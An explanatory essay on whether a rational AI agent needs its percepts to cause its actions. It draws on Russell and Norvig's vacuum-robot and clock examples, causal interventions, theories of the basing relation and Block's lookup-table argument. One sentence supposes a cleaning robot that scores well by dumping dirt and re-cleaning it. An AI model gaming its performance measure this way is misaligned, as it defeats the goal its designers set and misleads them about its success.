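# Does a rational artificial agent need a causal link between perception and action?

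## Agents, percepts and the meanings of "causal link"

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that takes the best available action given what it has perceived. Textbooks have used some version of this definition since the 1990s, for chess programs, automated taxis and vacuum cleaners. The word "given" can mean only that the action is right in light of what the agent has perceived, or it can mean that the perception also causes the action. The difference is hardly noticeable in an ordinary working machine, because the sensors drive the motors and the motors do the right thing. It becomes clear when a machine does the right thing while its sensors play no part, or play a part only by accident.

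### The textbook definition

The standard vocabulary comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the AI textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995). The chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Robots, people, and programs that read keystrokes and print text all qualify. Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

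Philosophers usually mean something narrower. On the standard theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. Some philosophers defend non-causal theories instead. The entry also allows for simpler agents that have no mental representations. A vacuum cleaner is presumably one of these, so the causal question about it has to concern percepts rather than beliefs.

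A percept is what an agent's sensors or inputs deliver to it at a given moment. In an exercise by Russell and Norvig, a vacuum robot has a photosensor on its underside that emits a 1 if there is dirt beneath the robot and a 0 if there is none. The robot sucks when there is dirt and otherwise moves on. Its agent function is the abstract mapping from every possible history of percepts to an action. We can picture this mapping as a table that lists "suck" beside each history ending in 1 and "move" beside each history ending in 0. The robot's agent program is the physical or computational process that implements the table. The table is endless unless we limit the length of the histories, but the program can be a single if-then rule.

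Russell and Subramanian formalize this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. The action at time t is f(Oᵗ), where f is the agent function and Oᵗ is the percept history up to t. At each step, the machine running the program uses only the current percept and the program's internal state to produce an action and a new internal state. Deliberation takes time, so the action that follows a percept is not necessarily a response to it. If the robot's processor needs three steps to classify a reading, the suction at step ten responds to the state of the floor at step seven.

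Judging the robot also requires a performance measure, a standard of success that someone outside the agent sets. It is easy to choose a bad measure. If the robot is scored on how much dirt it collects, it can do well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The chapter's later version, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, instead uses a measure of one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

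Russell and Norvig use these terms to define the ideal rational agent. For each possible percept history, it takes the action with the highest expected score on the performance measure, given the evidence in that history and any knowledge the designer built in. The simple dirt-sucking robot meets this definition in the later version's two-square world, where the layout is known, the sensor is reliable and cleaned floors stay clean, because no other agent has a higher expected score there. If the performance measure subtracts a point for every move, the robot no longer meets the definition, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

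Later editions keep the definition in substance, and Drake University teaches a version of it in its introductory AI course. The 1995 text has "on the basis of the evidence", while the later one has "given the evidence". The older phrase can sound causal, as when a juror decides on the basis of testimony, but in context it seems only to specify which evidence goes into the expectation. The newer phrase does that more plainly. Neither text has a clause about what must cause the action. *Intelligent Agents* adds that an agent's choice can depend on its percept history "but not on anything it hasn't perceived", which excludes other influences from the environment without requiring the percepts to have any influence.

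### Why rationality is not omniscience

Russell and Norvig imagine a man walking along the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. A cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him before he reaches the other side. Crossing was rational because it had a high expected value given what he had perceived, and he could not have foreseen the door. Someone with radar to detect the door, or a steel cage to repel it, would have been more successful but no more rational.

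Rationality therefore maximises expected performance, and only perfection maximises actual performance. The reason is partly practical, since nobody can design an agent that always does what turns out best without knowing the future. A good outcome also does not make an act rational, any more than a bad outcome makes it irrational, so a robot that happens to clean the floor is not rational on that basis alone.

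### Three ways to match the dirt

Suppose the robot is in a workshop at nine in the morning when sawdust lands beneath it and its suction starts. An onlooker sees the action match the dirt, but the match could have come about in quite different ways.

The robot's motor may have started because sawdust landed on the sensor, the reading went to 1, and the program responded by turning the motor on. The causal path from what an agent perceives to what it does is its perception-action link, and in this case the robot's link is intact.

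Alternatively, a timer may have switched on the robot's suction. At nine, the same timer also starts a saw, which throws sawdust on the floor. The photosensor still reads 1, but no wire runs from it to the motor. The timer is a common cause, a third factor that produces two matching events when neither causes the other. In the standard example, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and the storm that follows it.

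Or the match may be luck. A loose contact in the motor closes at the very moment when a carpenter shakes out an apron.

Repeated observation helps to distinguish luck from a causal connection. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both. If a third factor causes both, it also "screens off" one event from the other. Once we know whether the timer has fired, learning that there is sawdust doesn't change the probability of suction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose two leads fall ill together when they share tainted food, and the same numbers can be applied to the workshop.

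Suppose the timer fires in 10% of minutes. When it fires, sawdust lands and the suction runs with probability 0.8 each, independently. When it does not fire, each happens with probability 0.1, again independently. Sawdust and suction therefore each occur in 17% of minutes (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). They coincide in 7.3% of minutes, compared with about 2.9% (0.17 × 0.17) if they were independent overall.

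A match on a single morning is harder to explain. When sawdust and suction coincide, the probability that the timer fired is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%. In the other 12% of matches, the two events had separate causes. Sober's *Common Cause Explanation* describes the idea, which he finds in Bertrand Russell, Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon, that science and common sense should not attribute matching events to coincidence. That idea is attractive as a rule about patterns, but it does not establish what happened at nine o'clock today.

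### Covering the sensor

If the timer is reliable and the saw is the only source of dirt, an observer can't tell the timer-driven robot from the sensor-driven one just by watching. The observer can tell them apart by intervening: covering the photosensor, so that it reads 0 whatever lies beneath, and checking whether the suction still starts.

Covering the sensor is an intervention, meaning that it sets one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of both. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, but the gas knob stays where it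 was.

Both robots can be written as equations. Let D be dirt, P the percept, S suction and T the timer, each either 0 or 1. The sensor-driven robot has P = D and S = P. The timer-driven one has D = T, P = D and S = T. When there is dirt at nine, P = 1 and S = 1 for both robots. The cover replaces P = D with P = 0, so S becomes 0 for the sensor-driven robot but stays 1 for the timer-driven one. Causal influence diagrams extend graphs of such equations with an agent's decisions and utilities.

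The same contrast appears where chance is involved. In the workshop with the unreliable timer, and with a sensor that always reads the floor correctly, the suction runs in about 43% of the minutes when the sensor reads 1 and about 12% when it reads 0, so anyone who only observes will suspect a link. But if an engineer forces the reading to either value, the suction runs in 17% of minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the general result that two effects of a common cause carry information about each other when observed, but not when an intervention sets one of them, because the intervention cuts that effect off from the cause.

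A clumsy cover can spoil the test. The philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention, which the entry lists, translate easily:

- The cover must fix the reading completely, with no light leaking in at the edge.
- It must not affect the suction by another route, for instance by pressing on the off switch.
- Whatever leads someone to apply it must not also affect the suction separately. A technician who covers the sensor only on days when the timer is off will learn nothing.
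- It must leave the other causes of suction, such as the battery, as they were.

When the floor is clean, the reading is already 0, so a cover doesn't change it, and one has to force a reading of 1 instead.

The cover, if it works, reveals counterfactual dependence. An action depends on a percept in this sense if a different percept would have led to a different action. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. To apply it, one holds the past fixed, including the timer, and changes only the reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. Lewis ruled out reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, as in the argument that if the sensor had read 0, there would have been no sawdust, so the timer would not have fired, so the suction would not have started. That argument would make the timer-driven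 robot look responsive.

Dependence is good evidence of a causal link, but a link can exist without it. In the entry's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees the trigger move and holds back. If the first had not fired, the second would have, so the death does not depend on the first assassin's act, even though that act caused it. Philosophers call this preemption. The same thing can happen if the sensor-driven robot has a backup timer, B, that starts the suction at nine if the sensor has not. Then B = 1 − P, and S is 1 if either P or B is 1. When the sensor reads 1, it starts the motor and the backup stays idle. If the sensor were covered, the timer would start the motor instead, so the suction does not depend on the sensor that caused it.

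Lewis's remedy was to trace a chain of dependences. Here, the current in the sensor's wire depends on the reading, and the suction depends on the current. A later remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, holds the backup at its actual value, B = 0, and then sets P = 0. The suction now stops, which shows that the sensor contributed to it. According to the entry, no analysis so far fits every intuition about what caused what.

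The robot with the loose contact also keeps sucking when the cover is on. One therefore has to go back to counting matches to distinguish luck from a common cause, because the cover alone cannot do so.

### Actions, policies and agents

People apply the word "rational" to at least three things, and the workshop robots fare differently under each.

One thing we can judge is the single action. Sucking at nine o'clock was the best action given a reading of 1, and all three robots did it. If we judge only the percept and the action, the robot with the loose contact counts as rational, like the other two.

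Another is the policy, the rule that fixes what an agent does for each percept history. (In machine learning, training produces the policy.) Here every entry in the table has to be right, including entries for histories that never occur. Suppose sawdust can also fall at twenty past nine, when the timer is off. The right entry for a history ending in that reading is "suck", but the timer-driven robot moves on. So the textbook definition requires some sensitivity to percepts without mentioning causes. A table that is right for every history must have different entries wherever the best action differs, though the same entry throughout is just as good if one action is best whatever the sensors read.

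How much sensitivity this ensures depends on the range of environments. Russell and Subramanian score an agent function by its average performance over a set of possible environments, weighted by their probability, and call an agent perfectly rational if its function scores highest. If the set contains only workshops where sawdust falls on the timer's schedule, the timer-driven robot scores the same as the sensor-driven one. If it also includes workshops where careless carpenters drop sawdust at other times, the timer-driven robot scores lower.

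We can also assess the agent itself, the program running on its machine, separately from its actions. Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should look for the best program a given machine can run, because often no real program can compute the ideal function in time. They also note that a chess program working to a time limit will usually select the same move as a perfectly rational player. They call this agreement "accidental" in a sense, because further deliberation might have led the program to abandon the move.

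A causal condition is any proposed requirement that an agent's perception must cause its action, in some specified way, for the action or the agent to count as rational. It is an open question whether rationality requires a perception-action link at all, or only that the right action occurs. If it does require a link, the form of the requirement is also open. The simplest candidate is counterfactual dependence of this action on this percept, but the backup timer is a problem for it. Two other candidates are a policy that varies with the percepts and a causal path of the right kind from sensor to motor. The answer may differ between a single act and an agent. The textbook suggests that no link is required, at least where everything is known in advance. According to *Intelligent Agents*, the agent in such an environment "need not perceive or learn; it simply acts correctly", and an ordinary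 clock comes close to doing that.

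## A clock that is right without sensing anything

An ordinary wall clock has no sensors, yet it shows the right time as long as it stays in the place where someone set it. Russell and Norvig say we can regard a clock either as an inanimate object or as a simple agent that nearly always takes the right action, moving its hands at the proper rate. They call it a "degenerate" agent because its percept sequence is empty.

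The possible histories of such a clock differ only in the number of ticks that have passed, and the right action after each is to advance the hands. The clock has no sensor to cover and no percept to set from outside, so the test that separated the vacuum robots can't be applied to it. If an action could be rational only when a percept caused it, none of the clock's actions would be rational.

### The trip to Australia

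Suppose the clock's owner takes it from California to Australia. According to Russell and Norvig, the clock's right action would then be to set its hands back by six hours. (Brisbane is 18 hours ahead of California in the northern winter, and moving the hands forward 18 hours puts them in the same place as moving them back six.) The clock doesn't adjust, so it shows the wrong time. They say we do not get upset about this because we realise that clocks are "acting rationally, given their lack of perceptual equipment". The same reasoning applies to the man on the Champs-Élysées.

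Suppose the manufacturer somehow knew the date of the trip and built in a mechanism to adjust the hands by six hours at the right time. This pre-set clock would show the correct time in Brisbane. Russell and Norvig call its behaviour successful, but say that "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer" and not to the clock.

In Russell and Norvig's terms, the pre-set clock lacks autonomy. An agent lacks autonomy if its actions depend entirely on built-in knowledge, so that it doesn't need to pay attention to its percepts. It has autonomy to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Russell and Norvig note that this meaning is stronger than the one engineers often use when they call a vehicle autonomous because no human is currently controlling it.

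They do not call the pre-set clock irrational, and under their definition they could not, because the date of the flight is built-in knowledge and resetting on that date is therefore the rational action. Yet they give the clock no credit for showing the right time in Brisbane. Its lack of autonomy does not set it apart from the ordinary clock, which also has none and is still rational even though it shows the wrong time there.

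The credit also depends on facts outside the clock. If the maker knew of the owner's plans, those plans caused both the flight and, through the maker, the reset. If the maker picked a date at random and the owner happened to fly that day, the match is luck. The two clocks could have identical mechanisms, so nobody could tell by inspecting them which maker knew of the plans.

Russell and Norvig don't require an agent to be fully autonomous from the start. An agent with no built-in knowledge and no experience would have to act at random. Animals avoid this because they have evolved reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn. But behavior that relies on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions are false. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. The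 pre-set clock has the same weakness, since it will be six hours wrong if its owner misses the flight and stays in California.

This is the closest the 1995 textbook comes to a causal condition, since if an agent's experience "determines" its behaviour, it presumably causes it. Russell and Norvig present this as a requirement on intelligent agents, separate from the definition of rationality. They defend it largely on engineering grounds, arguing that an agent that learns will cope with more environments than one that relies on its maker's forecasts.

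### Rationality seen from outside and from inside

A clock can be right without knowing anything about time, so we can distinguish succeeding from succeeding because of the right sort of internal cause. In *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, Barnard and Simon (2003) use this distinction to separate two kinds of rational agent. An externally rational agent attains what an observer counts as a goal, and needs no particular internal machinery to do so. An internally rational agent represents the goal and represents its own behaviour as a means to it, and counts as rational whether or not it succeeds.

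The wall clock is externally rational at most. A watchman could instead sit in a windowless room behind the dial, counting the seconds and moving the hands because he wants the clock to be right. He would be internally rational, although the two clocks would look the same from the street.

Barnard and Simon argue that, however long we watched, a record of correct readings would be compatible with an agent that chose its movements because they lead to the goal, with one that has some much simpler disposition, and at the limit with one that moves at random and has been lucky. Without insight into the agent's motives, its successes do not favour any of these explanations. Anyone who denies that the merely successful agent is rational therefore needs a reason that is available to an outside observer, and Barnard and Simon doubt that there is one. They add that internal rationality depends on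 the external kind, because rules that connect means to ends have to come either from earlier agents that succeeded without having the rules or from trial and error that the agent simulates for itself.

The argument works against someone who only counts successes, but less well against an experimenter who can also change the conditions. If the experimenter says that the building is now in Brisbane, the watchman will move the hands back, whereas the clock will carry on as before. Barnard and Simon also make an exception for agents that we have designed ourselves, because we can examine how they work inside. Their main interest is in modelling economies, organisations and nations, which are much harder to study than a clock because nobody can inspect their internal workings.

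Neither kind of rationality requires perception. The watchman has a goal and a plan but sees nothing of the world outside. Barnard and Simon say that an internally rational agent with no perception, a single goal and a single behaviour could still be autonomous, provided the rule it follows is in some sense intrinsic to it. They also count a merely successful agent as minimally autonomous when no other agent is actively controlling it. The wall clock therefore has a little autonomy in their sense but none in Russell and Norvig's. The disagreement is mostly about the word "autonomy". Barnard and Simon start from its Greek roots, self and law, while Russell and Norvig have learning from experience in mind.

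### A definition that excludes the clock

One could also refuse to call the clock an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, complain that the textbook definition is too easy to satisfy. If an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then every program is an agent. They define an autonomous agent more strictly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses in the future.

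A payroll program fails the test for being an agent. We could say that it senses the world through its input and acts through its output, but its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker attached to a word processor typically fails for the same reasons, though one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes on the fly might pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a dark room. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass. Both clocks run continuously, but they fail because they sense nothing.

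The definition is explicit about how actions affect later percepts but vaguer about how percepts affect actions. The timer-driven vacuum robot affects what it senses, because its suction removes the sawdust and the sensor then reads 0. To exclude it, we need Franklin and Graesser's list of properties, where they say that every agent in their sense is reactive, meaning it responds in good time to changes in its environment.

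They concede that any such definition "must fail around the edges". Their definition requires a system to be generally responsive to count as an agent, but a responsive agent can still do the right thing on some occasion when its sensors play no part.

### The green light and the timer

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light. Its camera feeds a program that stores a reading, G, which is 1 when the light is green and 0 when it is red. A timer, T, goes from 0 to 1 forty seconds after the car stops. The light turns green, G becomes 1, and a few seconds later the timer runs out and the car moves off. No signal passes from the stored reading to the motor, so the car's movement, M, is given by M = T. Moving off was the best action given what the car had perceived, but the green light did not cause the car to move.

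This is a bad policy. If the light alternates between 30 seconds of red and 30 of green, and the car arrives at a random moment during the red, the timer will run out on green only if the car arrived in the first 20 seconds, so one start in three will be on red. An engineer could fix this by setting the timer to follow the light's schedule. The car would then always start on green, but the green light would not cause it to start, much as the pre-set clock is right in Brisbane without sensing where it is.

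Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action, from a basis, the reason for which someone acts. In *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, the philosopher Blake-Turner gives the example of taking an umbrella on a rainy day because it goes with his outfit. The rain is a normative reason for him to take it, but his basis is the outfit. Acting for a reason, in this sense, means doing something because of a consideration that favours it, rather than merely doing what the consideration favours.

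The same goes for belief. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She disregards the evidence, tosses a coin, and believes he is guilty because it came up heads. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but she holds it for a bad one. The basing relation is epistemologists' term for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most epistemologists think that a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason in this sense.

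A car may not have beliefs, or reasons in the full sense that a juror does, but we can ask a question of the same form about its reading: what must be true for the car to have moved on the basis of the green light?

### Causing, or being ready to cause

The most common answer is that the reason must be among the causes of the belief or action. Schönherr calls this view about belief "basing causalism": a reason is the basis of a belief only if it is part of the belief's causal history. Blake-Turner recounts that philosophers generally rejected the causal view of action until Donald Davidson changed their minds in 1963. The main argument for the causal view is that we usually have several good reasons for what we do and act on only some of them. A car at a junction might have three reasons to move off: the light is green, the junction is clear, and a driver behind wants to get past. It is hard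 to see what could determine which of these the car acted on, except which of them caused it to move.

Turri's argument is similar. If we learn that eyewitness testimony made no difference to whether or how strongly a juror believed the defendant was guilty, we conclude that the testimony wasn't her reason. So reasons make a difference. Something must also explain why one available reason is a person's basis and another is not. Turri argues that causation explains this, because causes make a difference too, but he admits that someone may yet devise a non-causal relation that explains it equally well. On his view, the timer-driven car did not move on the basis of the light.

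Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory is more permissive. It includes both reasons that caused the belief and reasons that would have caused it in the right circumstances. Swain calls a reason of the second kind a "pseudo-overdeterminant": it would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been missing but the reason and the belief had both still been there.

The timer-driven car fails Swain's test. Its camera is not connected to its motor, so without the timer, something else, such as a shove from behind, would have had to move it. Suppose instead that a standby car has a camera program that starts the motor on green if the timer has not already done so. The timer runs out first, so the camera program stays idle. If the timer had played no part and the car had still read green and moved, the reading would have caused the movement. By Swain's test, the standby car therefore moves on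 the basis of the green light.

Turri rejects Swain's test with a counterexample from baseball. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win 2–0, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Had Schilling not pitched, Martinez would have pitched and won. Martinez therefore passes Swain's test, even though he made no difference to the victory. The camera program in the standby car is in the same position as Martinez. Its readiness matters to anyone deciding whether to buy the car, but it doesn't explain this start.

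Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, discusses a dispositional account alongside the causal one. Roughly, a person holds a belief on the basis of a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. If we extend this to driving, a car that starts on the timer but would brake if the light went back to red is moving on the basis of the light.

### Interventions on the reading

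McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, tries to make the causal view exact, using two notions of cause that build on James Woodward's work. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while we hold all the other variables under consideration fixed at some value. X is an actual cause of Y, roughly, if changing X from its actual value would change Y while we hold the other direct causes at values that make no difference to Y by themselves. McCain requires the basis of a belief to be both a direct and an actual cause of that belief.

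Something can be a direct cause of an event without being an actual cause, or the reverse. In McCain's example, Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device malfunctions, but the wiring short-circuits and makes a spark, which starts a fire anyway. The device is a direct cause because, in a room with oxygen and no spark, there would be a fire only if the device worked. It is not an actual cause because, with the spark present, there would have been a fire whether or not it worked. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, since it caused the fire only by making the spark.

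In the timer-driven car, the light reading G is neither a direct nor an actual cause of the movement M, because changing G does not change M whether T is 0 or 1. Suppose instead that a guarded car moves only if the timer has run out and the light is green, so that M = T × G. If we hold T at 1 and set G to 0, the car stays put. The green reading is therefore both a direct and an actual cause, so it belongs to the basis of the movement.

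McCain has a stronger requirement for a person's reasons to justify a belief. Together, the reasons must be enough to sustain the belief when all its other direct causes are set to zero. The green reading fails this test because the guarded car does not move when T is set to 0. That seems right, since the car moved because its time was up and the light was green, and neither would have been enough alone.

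One objection to requiring direct causes is that if a person infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, the second belief does not count as based on the original evidence. McCain replies that the second belief still depends on that evidence. Similarly, if we list both the camera image and the stored classification "green" as variables in the guarded car, the basis would be the classification and not the image. Flowerree raises the directness objection in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, and also objects that the account may miss some of the features that undermine a belief's justification.

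On Turri's account, a reason is the basis for a person's belief if its causing the belief manifests one of their cognitive traits, such as a habit of trusting what they see. The causation need not be direct. Turri wants to exclude deviant causal chains, in which a reason produces the behaviour it supports but only by accident, and he sketches an extension to machines. A coffee machine makes a good pot of coffee when the result manifests the features that normally enable it to make coffee. If the machine catches fire and the fire happens to boil the water, the machine gets no credit for the coffee. Similarly, a car would get credit for starting on green only if the start manifested features that enable it to start on green, and a forty-second timer is not one of them.

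A working connection may still not be enough for acting on a good reason. Blake-Turner describes a bomb disposer, Geri, who cuts a wire because it is blue. Cutting the blue wire is the right thing to do for this type of bomb, but Geri believes that cutting any blue wire will defuse any bomb, and she would have cut it even if it had been the trigger. Her reason caused her action, but it was a good reason only by luck. A car that sets off at any patch of green in the image, including a pharmacy sign, is in much the same position when the patch happens to be a traffic light.

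### The superstitious lawyer

All of this assumes that basing involves causation, actual or at least hypothetical. Keith Lehrer challenged the assumption in 1971 with a story about a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that the client committed seven of them, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that he correctly recognises as showing the client's innocence of that murder. But he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the reasoning could never have convinced him without the cards.

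Lehrer thinks the reasoning can still give the lawyer knowledge. If it does, the lawyer must believe on the basis of the reasoning, because the cards are not a good reason. But only the cards cause his belief, so if Lehrer is right, a belief can be based on reasoning that does not cause it.

Causal theorists mostly reject the verdict. Alvin Goldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the more clearly he imagines the lawyer believing only because of the cards, the more wrong it seems to say that the lawyer knows. Turri agrees but concedes that he has found no plausible way to argue for this without begging the question, so the disagreement rests on conflicting intuitions.

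Swain tries to keep the verdict that the lawyer's belief is based on his reasoning, while also keeping some kind of causal connection. Suppose the cards had not caused the lawyer's belief but he had believed in his client's innocence anyway. His desire to think the client guilty would have blocked that belief, so it must have been absent, and without it the reasoning would have convinced him. The reasoning therefore passes Swain's test for basing. But Swain does not fully agree with Lehrer. Turri quotes Swain as seeing no ground for saying that the lawyer has knowledge.

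This reply makes the test too permissive. In an example from Joseph Tolliver, a student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the reverse. But she also knows how to calculate length from period. If the measurement had not produced her belief about the length, and she had held both beliefs anyway, she would have inferred the length from the period. Swain's test therefore counts each belief as a basis for the other. As the encyclopedia suggests, a defender of the test could try to rule out this extra inference.

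Doxastic accounts drop the causal requirement. On these accounts, it is enough that a person believes the reason is a good one, as the lawyer does. Turri objects that someone can judge two reasons to be good and believe for only one of them. In his example, a philosopher named Martin thinks that water on Mars and the abundance of suitable conditions elsewhere are both evidence of extraterrestrial life, but he is so tired from the job market that the water has no effect on him. Keith Korcz offers a compromise on which either a causal connection or a suitable belief about the reason is enough. Critics find this ad hoc, and Korcz still requires the reason to help cause the belief about it.

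Lehrer's verdict is less intuitive when applied to a machine. The timer-driven car could also run a program that correctly concludes, from the green light and the empty junction, that it should go. If a fault kept this conclusion from ever reaching the motor, few people would say that the car moved on the basis of it. Perhaps the lawyer seems different because he understands the proof and could defend his client with it in court.

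Believing and acting may also differ. Blake-Turner reports an argument by Kieran Setiya that believing something on the basis of evidence consists only in believing it and believing that the evidence supports it, whereas acting on a reason depends on causation. If Setiya is right, Lehrer could be right about the lawyer, and the timer-driven car would still not have moved on the basis of the green light. Blake-Turner prefers a causal view of both, because people have surplus reasons for their beliefs just as they do for their actions. He leaves open whether a disposition to treat something as a reason could determine which reason is the basis without causation.

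## A lookup table that gives every right answer

A clock has no percepts, and the timer-driven car's percepts don't affect when it moves. Russell and Norvig also describe an agent at the opposite extreme, whose every action depends on everything it has perceived. This table-driven agent adds each new percept to a stored history, looks up the whole history in a table, and performs the action listed there. Unlike the earlier table, which only described the vacuum robot's agent function, this table is part of the agent itself.

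Suppose the designer has filled in every row correctly. The agent then takes the best action after every possible history, so it is an ideal rational agent by the textbook definition. It also has a causal link between perception and action, because if you cover the photosensor while the robot is over dirt, the program reads a different row and the robot moves on. A robot arm that replays a memorised movement whatever its camera shows has no such link.

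The table also seems to pass the stricter tests for acting on the basis of a percept. The reading is both a direct and an actual cause of the suction, as McCain requires, provided we don't list the steps of the lookup as separate variables. This machine can normally act well because it looks up histories, which is close to what Turri requires.

Even so, the lookup seems to leave out the reasons for the actions. Dirt is a reason to suck because suction removes dirt and clean squares score points. The designer had to understand this to fill in the table, but the lookup would run the same way if the table listed the wrong actions.

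### Four objections to the table

In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig raise four objections to building an agent this way:

- A table for an agent that only plays chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. (A player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a game can last 50 moves a side.) That is roughly 10¹⁵⁴, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.
- The designer would need a very long time to fill it in.
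- The agent would have no autonomy, because the designer has already worked out all the best actions. If the environment changed in an unexpected way, the agent would be lost.
- Even if the agent could learn, and so gain some autonomy, it would take forever to learn the right value for every entry.

The objection about autonomy also applies to the clock, but it is less obvious how it applies to a table with a row for every history, however strange. But each entry is only as good as the designer's judgment of what that history would mean. If the chess authorities changed how the knight moves, the table would still list moves that were good under the old rules, and it would have no rows for many of the games the new rules allow.

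None of these objections implies that an agent using a complete and correct table would act irrationally. Russell and Norvig want designers to look for a short program that implements the same function as the table. In their example of a calculator's square-root key, the ideal mapping pairs each positive number with its root to, say, 15 decimal places, but a few lines of code can produce the same answers using Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess.

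### A machine with stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that the difference between the table and the short program matters for more than engineering, even if both give the same answers. He is writing about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, and he argues against the idea behind the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

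Block improves the test before attacking it. Judges may be too strict with a machine whose style is odd, and they are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone can define what makes a reply sensible. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent being might be paralysed or unwilling to talk. By this definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes to it.

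Block's counterexample works much like the table-driven agent, with typed remarks as percepts. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes how programmers store every possible one-hour conversation in which one party comes across as sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine repeats the search using everything said so far. McDermott adds that the table must also store the timing of each reply, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

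This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block nevertheless concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Russell and Norvig similarly credited the pre-set clock's success to its designer. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

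Psychologism doesn't require a machine to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He writes that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as searching a list of ready-made conversations, involve no intelligence.

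### Replies to Block

Many of the replies concern the table's size. If the judge can type up to 500 characters on a keyboard with 100 symbols, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible opening remarks. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot use this point to defend Turing. They read him as claiming only that any machine that passes the test in the actual world thinks, so a machine too large to exist is no counterexample. Block's argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Copeland and Proudfoot may therefore be right about the test as evidence of intelligence, but their defence doesn't answer his objection to it as a definition. Dowe and Hajek propose that a machine should also have to be reasonably small, so that it must compress information about the world. That would exclude the table, but a program's size is an internal property,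 so applying this requirement means no longer judging by behaviour alone.

One could also deny that the machine behaves as a person would. It has no replies after the first hour, and judges who compared notes might find the same replies in different conversations. McDermott accepts that Block needs a time limit and judges who do not confer. But a longer table would handle a longer test, up to the length of a human life, so this objection depends on where we set the time limit.

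Another objection is that Block's verdict would apply to any program, since people write all of them. Block answers that his machine's programmers had to anticipate each reply, whereas a machine with general ways of working out replies could deal with remarks its programmers had never thought of, so the intelligence it showed would be its own.

McDermott's own objection concerns where the entries come from. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to credit it with thought. Programmers routinely speed up programs by computing results in advance and storing them. Doing this automatically for every possible conversation would produce Block's table without anyone having to think up a reply. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the original program, with the same mental states and a shorter lifespan. He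 suggests that people find the table stupid because they look at the simple lookup procedure and forget the table it consults.

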